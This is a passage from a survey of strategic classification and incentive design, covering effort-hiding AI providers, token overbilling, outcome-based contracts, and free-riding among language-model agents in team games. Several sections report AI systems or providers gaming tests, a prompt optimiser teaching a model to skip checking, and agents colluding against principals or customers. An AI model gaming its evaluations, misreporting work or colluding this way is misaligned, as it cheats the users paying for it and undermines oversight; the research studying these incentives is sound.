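The first row is easy because the profile is given. For monotone rules, the principal builds the imitation graph and checks whether any strict arrow belongs to a cycle. For linear rules, each agent's preference for the profile can be written as a set of linear inequalities in the weights, and standard methods quickly find weights that satisfy them all or show that none exist. In the second row, the principal must also choose which admissible profile each agent should follow, and these choices affect one another.

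If no rule reaches everyone, the principal has to leave some agents out. With monotone rules, this means removing the fewest agents needed to rid the imitation graph of forbidden cycles. This is the feedback vertex set problem, which is NP-complete for general graphs. Alon and colleagues prove that any pattern of arrows can arise as an imitation graph, even with two features, so having few features does not make the problem easier.

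Limiting the number of features makes the best linear rule easier to find. With two features, only the ratio of the weights matters. Suppose each of 1,000 students can either study or cheat. Each student switches between the two at no more than one ratio, so the teacher needs to test at most 1,000 switching points and one ratio in each gap between them. With more features, the switching points become planes that divide the space of possible weights into regions, and the number of regions stays manageable as long as the number of features is fixed. Because a principal can find the best linear rule, it may prefer one even when a nonlinear rule could reach more agents.

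All the hardness results still hold when extra effort has a diminishing effect on features, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's original model. The algorithms for a given profile also work in this case, but those for any mix of admissible actions do not carry over directly. Alon and colleagues leave open how close a fast algorithm can come to the largest possible number of agents.

### When the answer can only be yes or no

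A rule that gives better imitators higher scores needs a range of scores. A bank that can only grant or refuse a loan can't give some applicants an extra reward for not gaming. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) studies this case. An applicant can improve, for example by taking a course in managing money, or game the rule by shifting spending between credit cards, and the bank can't see which. The bank wants many *true positives* (loans to qualified applicants) and few *false positives* (loans to unqualified ones). *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) presents the same theory and adds experiments.

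In the first version of the model, the principal has a list of possible criteria and decides which to accept. Each agent needs to meet only one accepted criterion and chooses the one that takes the least effort. Suppose a school can award a diploma for an exam, a project or an internship. The table shows how much effort each option would take each student and whether completing it would make the student truly qualified.

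| Student | Exam | Project | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 week, gaming | 2 weeks, real | out of reach |
| Ben | 1 week, real | 2 weeks, gaming | 3 weeks, real |
| Cara | out of reach | 1 week, real | out of reach |

If the school wants no false positives, a simple procedure finds the best rule. It starts by accepting every criterion, then keeps removing any that a student would game. Ana would game the exam, so the procedure removes it. Ben would have passed the exam honestly, but without it he would game the project, so the project is removed too. That leaves the internship, and only Ben gets a diploma.

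The procedure never removes a criterion that the school could have kept. It removes one only when some student prefers it to all the others still on the list and would game it. That student would also prefer it in any shorter list that includes it, so every such list leads to a false positive. Every list without false positives is therefore contained in the final one, and shortening the final list can only exclude students who would have improved. So any student who could become qualified under some rule without false positives does so under this one, and the school never has to weigh one group's improvement against another's.

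Ruling out every false positive can reduce the number of true positives. If the school accepted both the project and the internship, Ana and Cara would become qualified, but Ben would get a diploma by gaming the project. The school would have two true positives instead of one, but also one false positive. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that once the principal allows a limited number of false positives, finding the rule with the most true positives is NP-hard.

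The principal can also learn a rule from a sample of agents. Suppose there are 20 possible criteria. If the principal knows what each sampled agent could do, 338 agents are enough for the procedure to find, with 95% confidence, a rule under which at most 5% of the population are false positives. The share of true positives is then at most 5 percentage points below the highest share that a rule with no false positives could achieve. If the principal sees only which criterion each agent chose and whether the agent turned out to be qualified, a similar procedure needs up to about 2,400 agents.

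### Raising the bar or changing the weights

In the second version of the model, each agent has its own starting point, whereas in Alon and colleagues' model, all agents start from zero. Starting points matter because a yes-or-no rule affects only agents who start close enough to the threshold to reach it. In the related model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), agents near the threshold choose gaming, which takes less effort than improvement but, unlike improvement, may fail.

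Suppose borrowers are truly qualified if their savings score and card score add up to at least 100. A loan is worth $200 to them. Raising the savings score is a real improvement and costs $20 a point, while raising the card score is gaming and costs $10 a point. If the bank uses the true standard as its rule, anyone who starts with a total of at least 80 points can get a loan by gaming.

If the bank raised the threshold to 120, exactly those who were qualified from the start would get a loan, but nobody would have a reason to improve. Alternatively, the bank could count savings double, so that a dollar spent on either score buys the same number of points, and indifferent borrowers choose to improve. With a threshold of 150, a borrower with 45 for savings and 50 for cards adds 5 points of savings and becomes qualified. But a borrower with 60 for savings and 25 for cards needs only 2.5 more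 points of savings to get a loan, and is still far from qualified.

Ahmadi and colleagues study the case of one improvable and one gameable feature, measuring a linear rule by its true positives minus its false positives. They prove that whenever the true standard would encourage gaming, the best linear rule is one of these two kinds. To find the best rule, it is enough to try one threshold per borrower for the second kind. With many features, a fast algorithm can still decide whether some linear rule classifies everyone correctly and gets everyone who can improve to do so. But if the bank may use any rule, linear or not, deciding whether it can turn every applicant into a true positive is NP-hard.

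Naggita tests a practical approach, penalising false positives more heavily when training a classifier. The experiments use records of adult incomes, online courses and law students, plus an artificial dataset, and simulated agents change their features within a fixed budget. On the income data, an ordinary classifier accepted about 2.5 qualified agents for every unqualified one, while one trained with a heavy penalty accepted about 80. If a false positive costs eight times what a true positive earns, the first classifier loses money and the second makes a profit. Training with such a penalty generally worked better than raising the probability required to accept an agent.

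Too much caution also discourages improvement, because rejected agents stop trying when the target is too far away. This can happen even when a classifier's error is low. On the artificial dataset, two classifiers reached zero error, but only the one with the heavier penalty led every rejected agent to become qualified. The other correctly rejected some agents who had never improved.

These results depend on which feature changes count as real improvement, and the simulations just assume which ones do. For the income data, the list of improvable features includes the census's sampling weight, which nobody can improve because it reflects how many people a record represents.

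## Paying an AI provider whose effort cannot be seen

In the cases so far, agents had a fixed budget of effort and decided only how to divide it. A company that sells answers from a language model also decides how much effort to make, because each answer uses computing power that the company must pay for. The user is the principal, and the provider is the agent. The user sees the answer but not which model produced it or how much computing went into it, so the provider can save money without the user noticing.

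### What flat and per-token prices reward

Most providers charge either a flat subscription or a price per *token*, a unit of text such as a word or part of a word. Under a subscription, extra computing raises the provider's costs but not its revenue, so the provider gains by doing too little. Under a per-token price, it gains by making the model write or reason more than the task needs.

Under both, the provider can also profit by secretly running a cheaper model. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) give the example of a healthcare company that pays for the most advanced model to summarise medical notes. The provider could send some notes to a cheaper model, and the company would attribute any poor summaries to the randomness of language models.

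The provider also counts the tokens it bills for. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model produces "Damascus" as two tokens, the provider can report four and charge twice as much for the same word. They prove that a pricing rule that sums per-token prices removes the incentive to misreport only if each token's price is proportional to its number of characters. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) instead offers a statistical test that detects inflated counts. Neither remedy stops a provider from running a cheaper model than the one it charges for.

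Competition does not necessarily stop overuse of computing either. In an example from *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026), a user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, and two providers charge 25% more than their costs.

| | Accuracy | Provider's cost | Price | User's gain after paying | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, light computing | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 |
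| Provider 1, heavy computing | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |
| Provider 2, light computing | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.13 |
| Provider 2, heavy computing | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | –$10.60 | $2.50 |

The user prefers provider 1 whatever provider 2 does, so provider 1 can choose heavy computing and quadruple its profit. Together, the user and provider 1 would gain $1.15 from light computing but only $0.80 from heavy. In experiments with open models, the inefficiency of such markets reached 19%. The proposed remedy is a version of the second-price auction in which providers bid on both price and quality.

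Studies of companies that resell access to well-known models suggest that buyers do not always get what they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 connections that three resellers sold as particular models. Eleven failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of the questions in a medical benchmark correctly when accessed through Google, but only about 37% through the resellers.

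In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Answers differed from those of the official model at seven of the ten cheap resellers and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap this large could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Altered instructions or settings can also change a model's answers, so neither study proves that a reseller substituted a cheaper model. Both studies also provide little evidence about the companies that develop the models.

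### Paying only for success

A *contract*, in the economic theory of hidden effort, makes payment depend on measured results. Suppose a provider can run a cheap model, which costs it $1 per task and succeeds half the time, or a strong model, which costs $3 and succeeds 90% of the time. Success is worth $20 to the user. Under a flat fee of any size, the provider makes more money with the cheap model. If the user pays only for success, the provider's expected profit depends on the payment as follows:

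| Payment for success | Profit with the cheap model | Profit with the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $1.00 | $0.60 |
| $5 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| $6 | $2.00 | $2.40 |

The strong model costs $2 more and raises the chance of payment by 40 percentage points, so it is worth running only if the payment is at least $2 / 0.4 = $5. At exactly $5 the provider is indifferent, and the theory assumes it then does what the user wants.

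The user pays $4.50 on average, which leaves the provider a surplus of $1.50 above its cost, called a *rent* in economics. The provider receives it because it could earn $1.50 with the cheap model under the same contract, so the strong model has to be at least as profitable. The user keeps $13.50 on average. Paying $2 per success would be enough to get the cheap model, but would leave the user only $9.

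If the user could fine the provider for failure, the rent would disappear. Paying $3.50 for success and fining $1.50 for failure keeps the $5 difference that makes the strong model worth running, but the provider only breaks even. *Limited liability*, a limit on how severely an agent can be punished, rules out such fines. In most of these economic models, it means payments can't be negative, which fits a market where money flows only from user to provider.

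The rent can also discourage users from choosing the strong model. That model is worth its extra $2 cost whenever success is worth more than $5. But the user's expected payment rises by $3.50, from $1 to $4.50, so the user wants the strong model only if success is worth more than $8.75.

### Noisy tests and unknown costs

Saig and colleagues introduced contracts of this kind for language models in a 2024 paper. They found that the payment depends on how well the test separates the models, not on how hard the task is. They calculated a contract for each of two sets of programming problems that would get a provider to run the largest of three CodeLlama models. The contract for the easier set cost more because the large model's lead over the smaller ones was narrower there.

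Noise in the test also narrows the strong model's lead. In the example above, suppose the test gives the wrong result 10% of the time. The strong model then passes 82% of the time and the cheap one still passes 50%, so the payment has to rise from $5 to $6.25, which raises the provider's rent from $1.50 to about $2.13. A user can make up for a poor test by paying more, as long as the strong model still passes more often.

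The user may not know the provider's costs. If it knows only an upper limit on how much more the strong model costs, it can base the contract on that limit. Saig and colleagues prove that the lowest expected payment that is sure to work is

largest possible cost difference / (1 – false positive rate / true positive rate).

Designing the payment is the same problem as designing a statistical test of whether the strong model wrote the answer. The false positive rate is how often the cheap model earns the payment, and the true positive rate is how often the strong one does. With a cost difference of $2 and rates of 50% and 90%, the formula gives an average payment of $4.50, as before. If the user knows only that the difference is at most $2.40, the user has to pay $5.40 on average. If there are several cheaper models, the formula uses the one that is hardest to tell from the strong model.

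In the experiments, not knowing the costs raised the expected payment by about 15%, both for programming and for conversations that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. The user still has to know how often each model passes. The user can get these rates from past data only while the provider's models and the user's tasks stay much the same.

### Choosing a model and a token budget

A provider often decides how long a model may reason as well as which model to run. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a provider that makes both choices under a *linear contract*, which pays it a fixed share of the value it produces. They assume that accuracy rises with the number of tokens x according to

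accuracy = M · (1 – e^(–k·x)).

M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, in percentage points, and k is how quickly it gets there. Each extra token adds less than the one before. If the provider receives a share a of the value and pays c per token, its profit is a · accuracy – c · x, with money measured in units of what one point of accuracy is worth to the user. The profit is highest when

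x = (1/k) · ln(a/τ), where τ = c / (M·k).

The provider spends nothing if its share is below τ, because even the first token would cost more than it earns. Above τ, accuracy is M · (1 – τ/a).

For example, a cheap model might have M = 50 and c = 0.01 and a strong one M = 80 and c = 0.036, with k = 0.005 for both. Then τ is 0.04 for the cheap model and 0.09 for the strong one. At low shares the provider earns more with the cheap model. Profit from the strong model rises faster with the share because that model is more accurate, and it overtakes profit from the cheap model at a share of about 36%, called the *switching threshold*.

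| Provider's share | Model it runs | Accuracy | Left for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Cheap | 40.0 | 32.0 |
| 30% | Cheap | 43.3 | 30.3 |
| 36% | Strong | 60.0 | 38.4 |
| 50% | Strong | 65.6 | 32.8 |

If the provider had only one model, the best share for the user to offer would be the square root of τ, which is 20% for the cheap model and 30% for the strong one. But this provider still runs the cheap model at 30%, because the threshold for switching is 36%. The user must choose between offering 20% for the cheap model and 36% for the strong one, and keeps more by offering 36%. If the threshold were below 30%, the user could offer 30% and get the strong model. If the strong model has the lower τ, there is no threshold, because the provider prefers the strong model at every share that makes any work worthwhile.

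Even at the best share, the provider uses only 277 tokens, while 482 would maximise the combined gain of user and provider. The user could fix this by charging the provider a fee of about 55 points in advance and then giving it the full value of its work, which economists call "selling the firm". The provider would then bear every cost and keep every benefit, so it would choose the efficient model and budget. Limited liability also rules out this arrangement, so the user gets only 38.4 points.

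To test the theory, Sreenivas and Larson fitted the accuracy curve to small open models on mathematics problems and general exam questions. The fit was close once they allowed for the tokens that a model uses before it gives any correct answers, about 1,000 for some reasoning models on the mathematics problems. They then had a learning algorithm choose the model and the budget over 2,000 rounds. For two Llama models on mathematics, the theory predicted a switch at a share of 37%, and the algorithm switched at 41%. The predictions for most other pairs were about as close. In one pair, the tokens the reasoning model used before giving any correct answers cost so much that no share made it worth running, and the algorithm stayed with the cheaper model.

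These experiments show that a profit-maximising provider could learn the predicted behaviour. They can't be used to estimate how often real providers face such a threshold, because Sreenivas and Larson picked token costs that would usually produce one. When they replaced the algorithm with larger language models instructed to maximise profit, the models moved towards the stronger option as the share rose but spent fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

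### Inspecting only some answers

The contracts so far assume that the user can measure quality for free. If checking an answer has a fixed cost, the best share stays the same, but the user should offer a contract only if the amount they keep is more than that cost. The user can also save money by checking only some answers.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) analyses contracts in which the user first sees a cheap signal, such as the length of an answer or the result of a few tests. The contract states in advance which signals will lead to a costly inspection and how much the user pays the provider in each case.

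Their first experiment uses real answers to 805 prompts. The provider can run GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o, and the cheap signal is whether an answer has at least 250 characters. For 30 cents, a person compares the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that wins this comparison is worth $2 to the user. The best contract gets the provider to run GPT-4o with these terms:

- The user inspects only short answers and pays 47 cents for each one that wins.
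- It pays 3 cents for each long answer without inspecting it.

The 3 cents is meant to deter the provider from running GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gives short answers twice as often as GPT-4o and so gives the provider more chances at the 47 cents. GPT-4o mini writes long answers about as often as GPT-4o does, so the 3 cents does little to discourage its use.

Only 11% of GPT-4o's answers are short enough to inspect, so inspection costs the user about 3 cents per answer on average. The user keeps $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that does not adapt. The provider earns a rent, since it receives about 5 cents for an answer that costs it less than half a cent. When Saig and colleagues resampled the prompts, the adaptive contract was strictly better about 90% of the time, with gains mostly between 1.5% and 21%.

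Their second experiment uses the success rates of six OpenAI models at fixing software bugs. The user runs two tests and can then pay for eight more. If tests are cheap, it is best to run the other eight only when both of the first two succeed. At a higher price, it is best to run them only when both fail, and at a still higher price, it is best not to run them at all. At one cost per test, the best design was three initial tests followed by up to 17 more.

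### How hard it is to find the best contract

Standard methods quickly find the best payments for a given inspection plan, but the number of plans doubles with each additional possible signal and passes a million at 20 signals. Saig and colleagues give fast algorithms for two cases. In the first, the provider has only a few models to choose from. In the second, the user wants the most expensive model and the two evaluations are independent for any given model, as with randomly chosen tests. The second case always has an optimal contract that pays for at most one signal and one inspection result.

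Both algorithms assume that higher scores indicate more expensive models. Without this assumption, even finding a contract within a constant factor of the best is NP-hard. The cost of inspection can also cancel out the entire gain. If an answer is worth $2 and costs $1 to produce, and telling it from a worthless one takes a $1 inspection, no contract gives the user a net gain.

If the user has to pay for an inspection to find out whether a task succeeded, there is no best contract, because the user can always save money by inspecting fewer tasks at random and paying more for each success it finds. Suppose it inspects every task and pays $5 for each success. If it instead inspected 1% of tasks and paid $500 for each success it found, the provider's expected payment would be the same, and the inspection bill would fall by 99%. Inspecting 0.1% and paying $5,000 would reduce the bill further,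 but continuing this way soon makes the payments absurdly large.

Saig and colleagues show that either of two realistic restrictions solves this problem. The first is that inspection can only reduce the payment. The second is that the user can't commit to a probability of inspection, so the provider believes the user will inspect at random only if the user is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. Random inspection can still save a little money under either restriction. In one example, the total cost falls from 6.6 to 6.375 under the first and to 6.315 under the second.

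### When the provider can fake success

All these contracts assume that the user knows what the provider can do. A higher payment makes up for noise in the test results, but it doesn't help if the provider can use a cheap program that recognises the tests, as in the billing example, and passes them as often as the strong model.

The adaptive contract for GPT-4o has a similar weakness, because it treats the length of answers as fixed by the choice of model. The provider could tell GPT-4o mini to keep every answer short. In the data, 39% of that model's short answers win the comparison. If that rate held, the provider would receive 18 cents per answer instead of about 5, and the user would pay for an inspection every time. The rate would probably fall because many questions need a long answer, but the provider would still gain as long as about 10% of answers won.

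In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) simulated a package of measures, including audits and performance reviews, for an assistant that works for the same user over a long period. The package cut the rate of gaming from 33% to 12%. But Su wrote the rules for how the simulated agent responds to incentives, so real agents may behave differently.

### Who responds to the money?

A contract works only if whoever chooses the model and the token budget cares about being paid. Experiments that offer money to the language model itself have mostly found no benefit. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros. Promising money for correct answers had no detectable effect. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), offers of money raised the motivation that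 models reported before a task but slightly lowered their performance.

In 240 runs of two models, Su compared prompts that mentioned incentives with a policy that gave the models more compute when they needed it. The prompts made no detectable difference, but the policy raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at nearly five times the cost.

Models can still respond to incentives when a game gives them a payoff and a costly choice. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues (2025) in which some models offered contracts and others chose how much effort to make. More deliberation brought the models' behaviour closer to the theory's predictions. The prompt in such a game states what effort costs and what it earns, whereas a model that is simply adding numbers neither pays for its own computing nor receives the money.

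The provider does both, so it is the natural party to the contract. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that AI agents may nevertheless behave as if they wanted money, because providers design and train them with profit in mind. They cite Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as evidence. Anthropic let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to medium. Users then complained of worse results on complex work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret this as a gain for the provider at the users' expense. But the changes also made the tool faster, so they are weak evidence that the agent acts to increase profit.

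Users rarely write the contract, since providers normally set the prices. However, Amazon's 2026 guidance for businesses recommends paying AI services by results, for example a fixed sum for each job candidate successfully screened and another for each hire. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few providers dominate the market, only customers with enough bargaining power will negotiate such terms.

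## Effort inside a team of language-model agents

A contract with one provider can tie pay to that provider's results. When several agents produce a single result together, the principal may see only the total and not what each agent put in. Suppose two agents from different vendors build a program and split the money it earns equally. Each can spend $3 on careful work, which adds $4 to the earnings. If both do so, they earn $8 at a cost of $6. But an agent that spends $3 gets back only $2 of the $4 it adds. The table shows one agent's profit.

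| | Other agent works | Other agent doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Works | $1 | –$1 |
| Doesn't work | $2 | $0 |

Each agent earns $1 more by not working, whatever the other agent does, so neither works and both miss out on a $1 profit. Economists call this the *free-rider problem*.

An unequal split does not help, because each agent needs at least 75% of what it adds, and they can't both get that. More elaborate rules also fail if the team always shares out exactly what it earns. For both agents to work, each must lose at least $3 in pay if earnings drop from $8 to $4, so their combined pay must drop by at least $6, but under these rules it drops by only $4.

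### Why no exact sharing rule works

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that the difficulty is general. Under the assumptions below, no rule that always shares out exactly the team's output makes efficient effort an equilibrium, even if the rule changes pay abruptly at a target or fines some of the agents. Efficient effort maximises output minus the total cost of effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives the assumptions and a full proof. The team has at least two agents, each can vary its effort continuously, and pay can depend only on total output. Each agent cares only about its money and its own effort. Output rises smoothly with each agent's effort, but never at an increasing rate, and the cost of effort rises smoothly, but never at a decreasing rate. Efficient effort is above zero for every agent.

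The proof considers a small cut in effort from the efficient level, where the last bit of effort costs an agent as much as it adds to output. An agent that lets output fall by a cent therefore saves about a cent. Nobody can tell which agent did it, so the rule has to cut every agent's pay by about a cent to deter them all. In a team of ten, total pay would have to fall by about ten cents, but the output to be shared has fallen by only one cent.

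In the all-or-nothing example, an equal split would be enough to induce careful work if it cost $1.50. When effort is continuous, an equal split always leads agents to skip some worthwhile effort. Suppose each unit of effort adds $4 to output, and e units cost an agent e² dollars. Two agents maximize their total gain, at $8, by making 2 units of effort each. Under an equal split, each makes 1 unit and the total gain is $6. In a team of ten, each would make only a tenth of the efficient effort.

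### An outsider who keeps the difference

The theorem no longer applies if an outside party can keep some of the output. In Border's example, agents get a bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. For the two agents building a program, the outsider could pay each of them $3.50 if earnings reach $8 and keep everything if earnings are lower. An agent that expects the other to work would then lose $3.50 and save $3 by not working.

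But an agent that expects the other not to work will not work either. A harsher rule solves this by paying each agent $4 when earnings are $8, and adding or subtracting the full difference when earnings are higher or lower. Each agent then gains $4 from its own work, whatever the other does. If one agent doesn't work, both get nothing and the outsider keeps $4. If the program unexpectedly earns $10, each agent gets $6 and the outsider has to add $2. If neither works, each owes $4, which limited liability would rule out.

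Holmstrom concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships, because the owners can play this role. However, Eswaran and Kotwal point out in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984) that the outsider also has a moral hazard. Under the bonus rule, the outsider keeps $1 if both agents work and $4 if one doesn't. It could secretly pay one agent $1 not to work, which would leave the outsider and that agent better off at the other agent's expense. Eswaran and Kotwal offer this as a reason such schemes are less common than supervision.

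If agents dislike risk, a team may not need an outsider. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one randomly chosen agent when output is low. The money stays in the team, but the risk of punishment can be enough to make everyone work.

### The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* tests how language models behave when effort mainly benefits a teammate. In its Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, each of two agents has a case with four options. The agent can see the value of each option but not which one is unsafe, and it should choose the most valuable safe option. The game has three steps:

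- *Work*: each agent can answer a simple question for 0.35 points. Alternatively, it can give up that reward and pay 0.10 to learn which option is unsafe in the *other* agent's case.
- *Warning*: an agent that paid can post an anonymous note naming the unsafe option.
- *Choice*: each agent chooses an option in its own case. A correct choice earns it 0.15, and both agents get another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

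At the standard price of 0.10 points, each agent ends up with 0.55 points if both buy and share the information, and 0.35 if neither does. An agent that buys alone ends up with −0.10, while the other gets 0.50. Buying is therefore worthwhile only if the other agent is at least 90% likely to buy too, so the agents mainly need to trust each other. If the price is above 0.15, a selfish agent should never buy, although both agents would gain from buying as long as the price is below 0.30. The situation is a free-rider problem like the one in the example only between those two prices.

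Fourteen open-weight and four proprietary models played at the standard price. The study separately measured how often agents bought information, posted correct warnings and used the warnings they received. "Information used" in the table is the share of all agents that received a correct warning and then chose correctly.

| Model | Bought information | Information used | Both agents correct |
|---|---|---|---|
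| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 51% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 59% | 53% | 27% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65% | 51% | 21% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44% | 44% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78% | 9% | 0% |
| Random choices | 56% | 6% | 12% |

The other ten open-weight models succeeded in about 1% of games or fewer. They did worse than random choice, probably because the most valuable option was always the unsafe one, so an agent without a warning would naturally choose it. Gemma 2 often paid for information, but this rarely led to a correct choice. Some failures had little to do with incentives, since more than half of the agents played by Fable and Muse broke the required answer format at some point, and the game counts a missing final choice as unsafe.

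Higher prices reduced buying, but by less than they would for purely selfish agents. At a price of 0.20, where a selfish agent should never buy, Sol still bought 78% of the time and Opus 53%. At 0.40, Sol bought 4% of the time and Opus 13%.

A second experiment fixed the other agent's behaviour so that buying always led to team success, and varied the buyer's share of the 1-point team reward. Buying earns the buyer more than not buying if the share is more than 0.35 plus the price, or 45% at the standard price. Sol, Nemotron and Opus switched to buying within 1 to 3 percentage points of the predicted share, on average. Sol and Nemotron never bought when buying would have earned them fewer points. Opus did so in 46% of such cases, Muse in 70% and Fable in 98%, although all three could say which action earned more. They often explained that they put the other agent's safety above a small gain.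 So when the shares are badly set, a model that follows its incentives exactly helps the team less than one that buys at a loss.

Trust is harder in larger teams. With ten agents, buying is worthwhile only if each of the others is about 99% likely to buy. Opus bought 90% of the time in teams of two but 15% in teams of ten, and none of its teams of six or more succeeded. Sol still bought 96% of the time in teams of ten, but only 69% of those teams succeeded because a team fails if even one agent doesn't buy.

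Rewarding team success can also teach agents to skip checking. The study used GEPA, which rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. Muse's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while its rate of buying information fell from 51% to almost zero. The new instructions were to treat the most valuable option as unsafe. When value no longer predicted which option was unsafe, success fell to 12.5%. A new method, CREDIT, trains on sets of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, and gives credit for buying information only if it helps in every case in the set. With CREDIT, Muse bought information every time and always succeeded, whichever option was unsafe.

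### Side payments and mediators

Agents may also be able to solve the problem by making binding agreements with one another. Suppose the two agents building a program agree that an agent that doesn't work must pay the other $1.50. If only one works, each makes 50 cents. Each agent then earns more by working whatever the other does, since it makes $1 instead of 50 cents if the other works and 50 cents instead of nothing if the other doesn't. No outsider has to take any of the money. Holmstrom's theorem doesn't apply because payments depend on what each agent did, not only on the total they produce.

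The agents could instead use a *mediator*, which acts for those that delegate to it. The mediator announces that it will do the careful work for both agents if both delegate, and will do no work for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than acting independently, and each agent earns $1 if both delegate. The agents don't need to pay each other.

Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a theorem that covers both devices. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the game, binding contracts or a mediator can make that outcome arise in equilibrium. So can repeated play, either with the same partners or with changing partners who can see one another's past behaviour, provided that further rounds are likely enough. In the proof, players follow the better plan and return to the old equilibrium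 if anyone deviates. But the old outcome remains an equilibrium, since agents can all reject the contract and refuse to work.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested these devices with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of the four games is close to joint production. Each of three agents can contribute a point, which becomes 1.5 points and is split equally among the three. The models were told to maximise their own points. For contracts and mediation, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and they then played under the winning proposal.

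In the table, 0 is the result if nobody cooperates and 1 is the result if everyone does. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Device | Average result | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with full history | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, with partners' own history | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
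| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the joint-production game, 94% of proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players did. Mediators did less well on average, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to them. Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand than a partner's history, but stresses that the experiment compared particular designs and that other designs might rank differently.

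The gains from contracts were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would get if everyone cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

If cooperation is already an equilibrium, a mediator can bring it about by promising a payment that it never has to make. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give an example in which two firms must choose the same communication format for their agents. A mediator promises a bonus to a firm that picks the recommended format when the other doesn't. Both then pick it, and the mediator pays nothing. A similar promise would work in the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game at the standard price. Offering 0.50 points to any agent that buys information when the other doesn't would make buying each agent's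 best choice whatever the other did, and if both bought, neither would receive the bonus.

### Observation, enforcement and collusion

A contract that depends on actions requires someone to observe them. In CoopEval the actions are visible, so its results don't show that contracts would work when effort is hidden. A log can show that a coding agent ran a set of tests, but not that it looked for the faults the tests miss. A mediator that does the work itself avoids this problem, because it only has to observe which agents have delegated.

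Commitments must also be binding. The $1.50 penalty deters nobody if an agent can skip the work and then refuse to pay, and a mediator has to follow the plan it announced. Tewolde and colleagues add that a promise to pay does not bring about cooperation in such dilemmas if an agent can make it alone, so later designs require the other agents to accept a contract before it takes effect. Madmon and Tennenholtz think payments are realistic on platforms that already charge for computing or access, but not in open-source or decentralised systems, where often nobody can enforce them.

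The same devices can help agents cooperate at the expense of others. For example, two sellers' agents could agree that whichever cuts its price must pay the other, which would benefit both sellers and harm their customers. Tewolde therefore wants people testing these devices to ask who benefits and who is harmed. Agents may also collude against their own principal. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, study agents that work on a project in sequence and share information the principal lacks. Under limited liability, bargaining between these agents may not produce an efficient result, so the principal has a reason to influence how they divide the gains.

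## Applicants who leave out unfavourable features

An agent can improve its result just by leaving out information that counts against it. For example, a software vendor might list only the tests on which its agent did well, and the buyer often can't tell whether the vendor left out a result or never ran the test.

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem through college admissions. Many US colleges have asked for a score on at least one of the SAT and the ACT. Some applicants take only one test, perhaps because their school requires it or the date of the other doesn't suit them. Others take both and submit only the score that helps them. If everyone took both tests, a college could reject anyone who submitted only one score, but because some applicants take only one, this rule would also reject people who withheld nothing.

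### Two test scores, one of them missing

In the paper's main example, each score is either high or low, and the eight possible records are equally common. The table assumes 100 applicants with each record.

| First test | Second test | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 90 | 10 |
| High | Low | 70 | 30 |
| High | Missing | 60 | 40 |
| Missing | High | 60 | 40 |
| Low | High | 30 | 70 |
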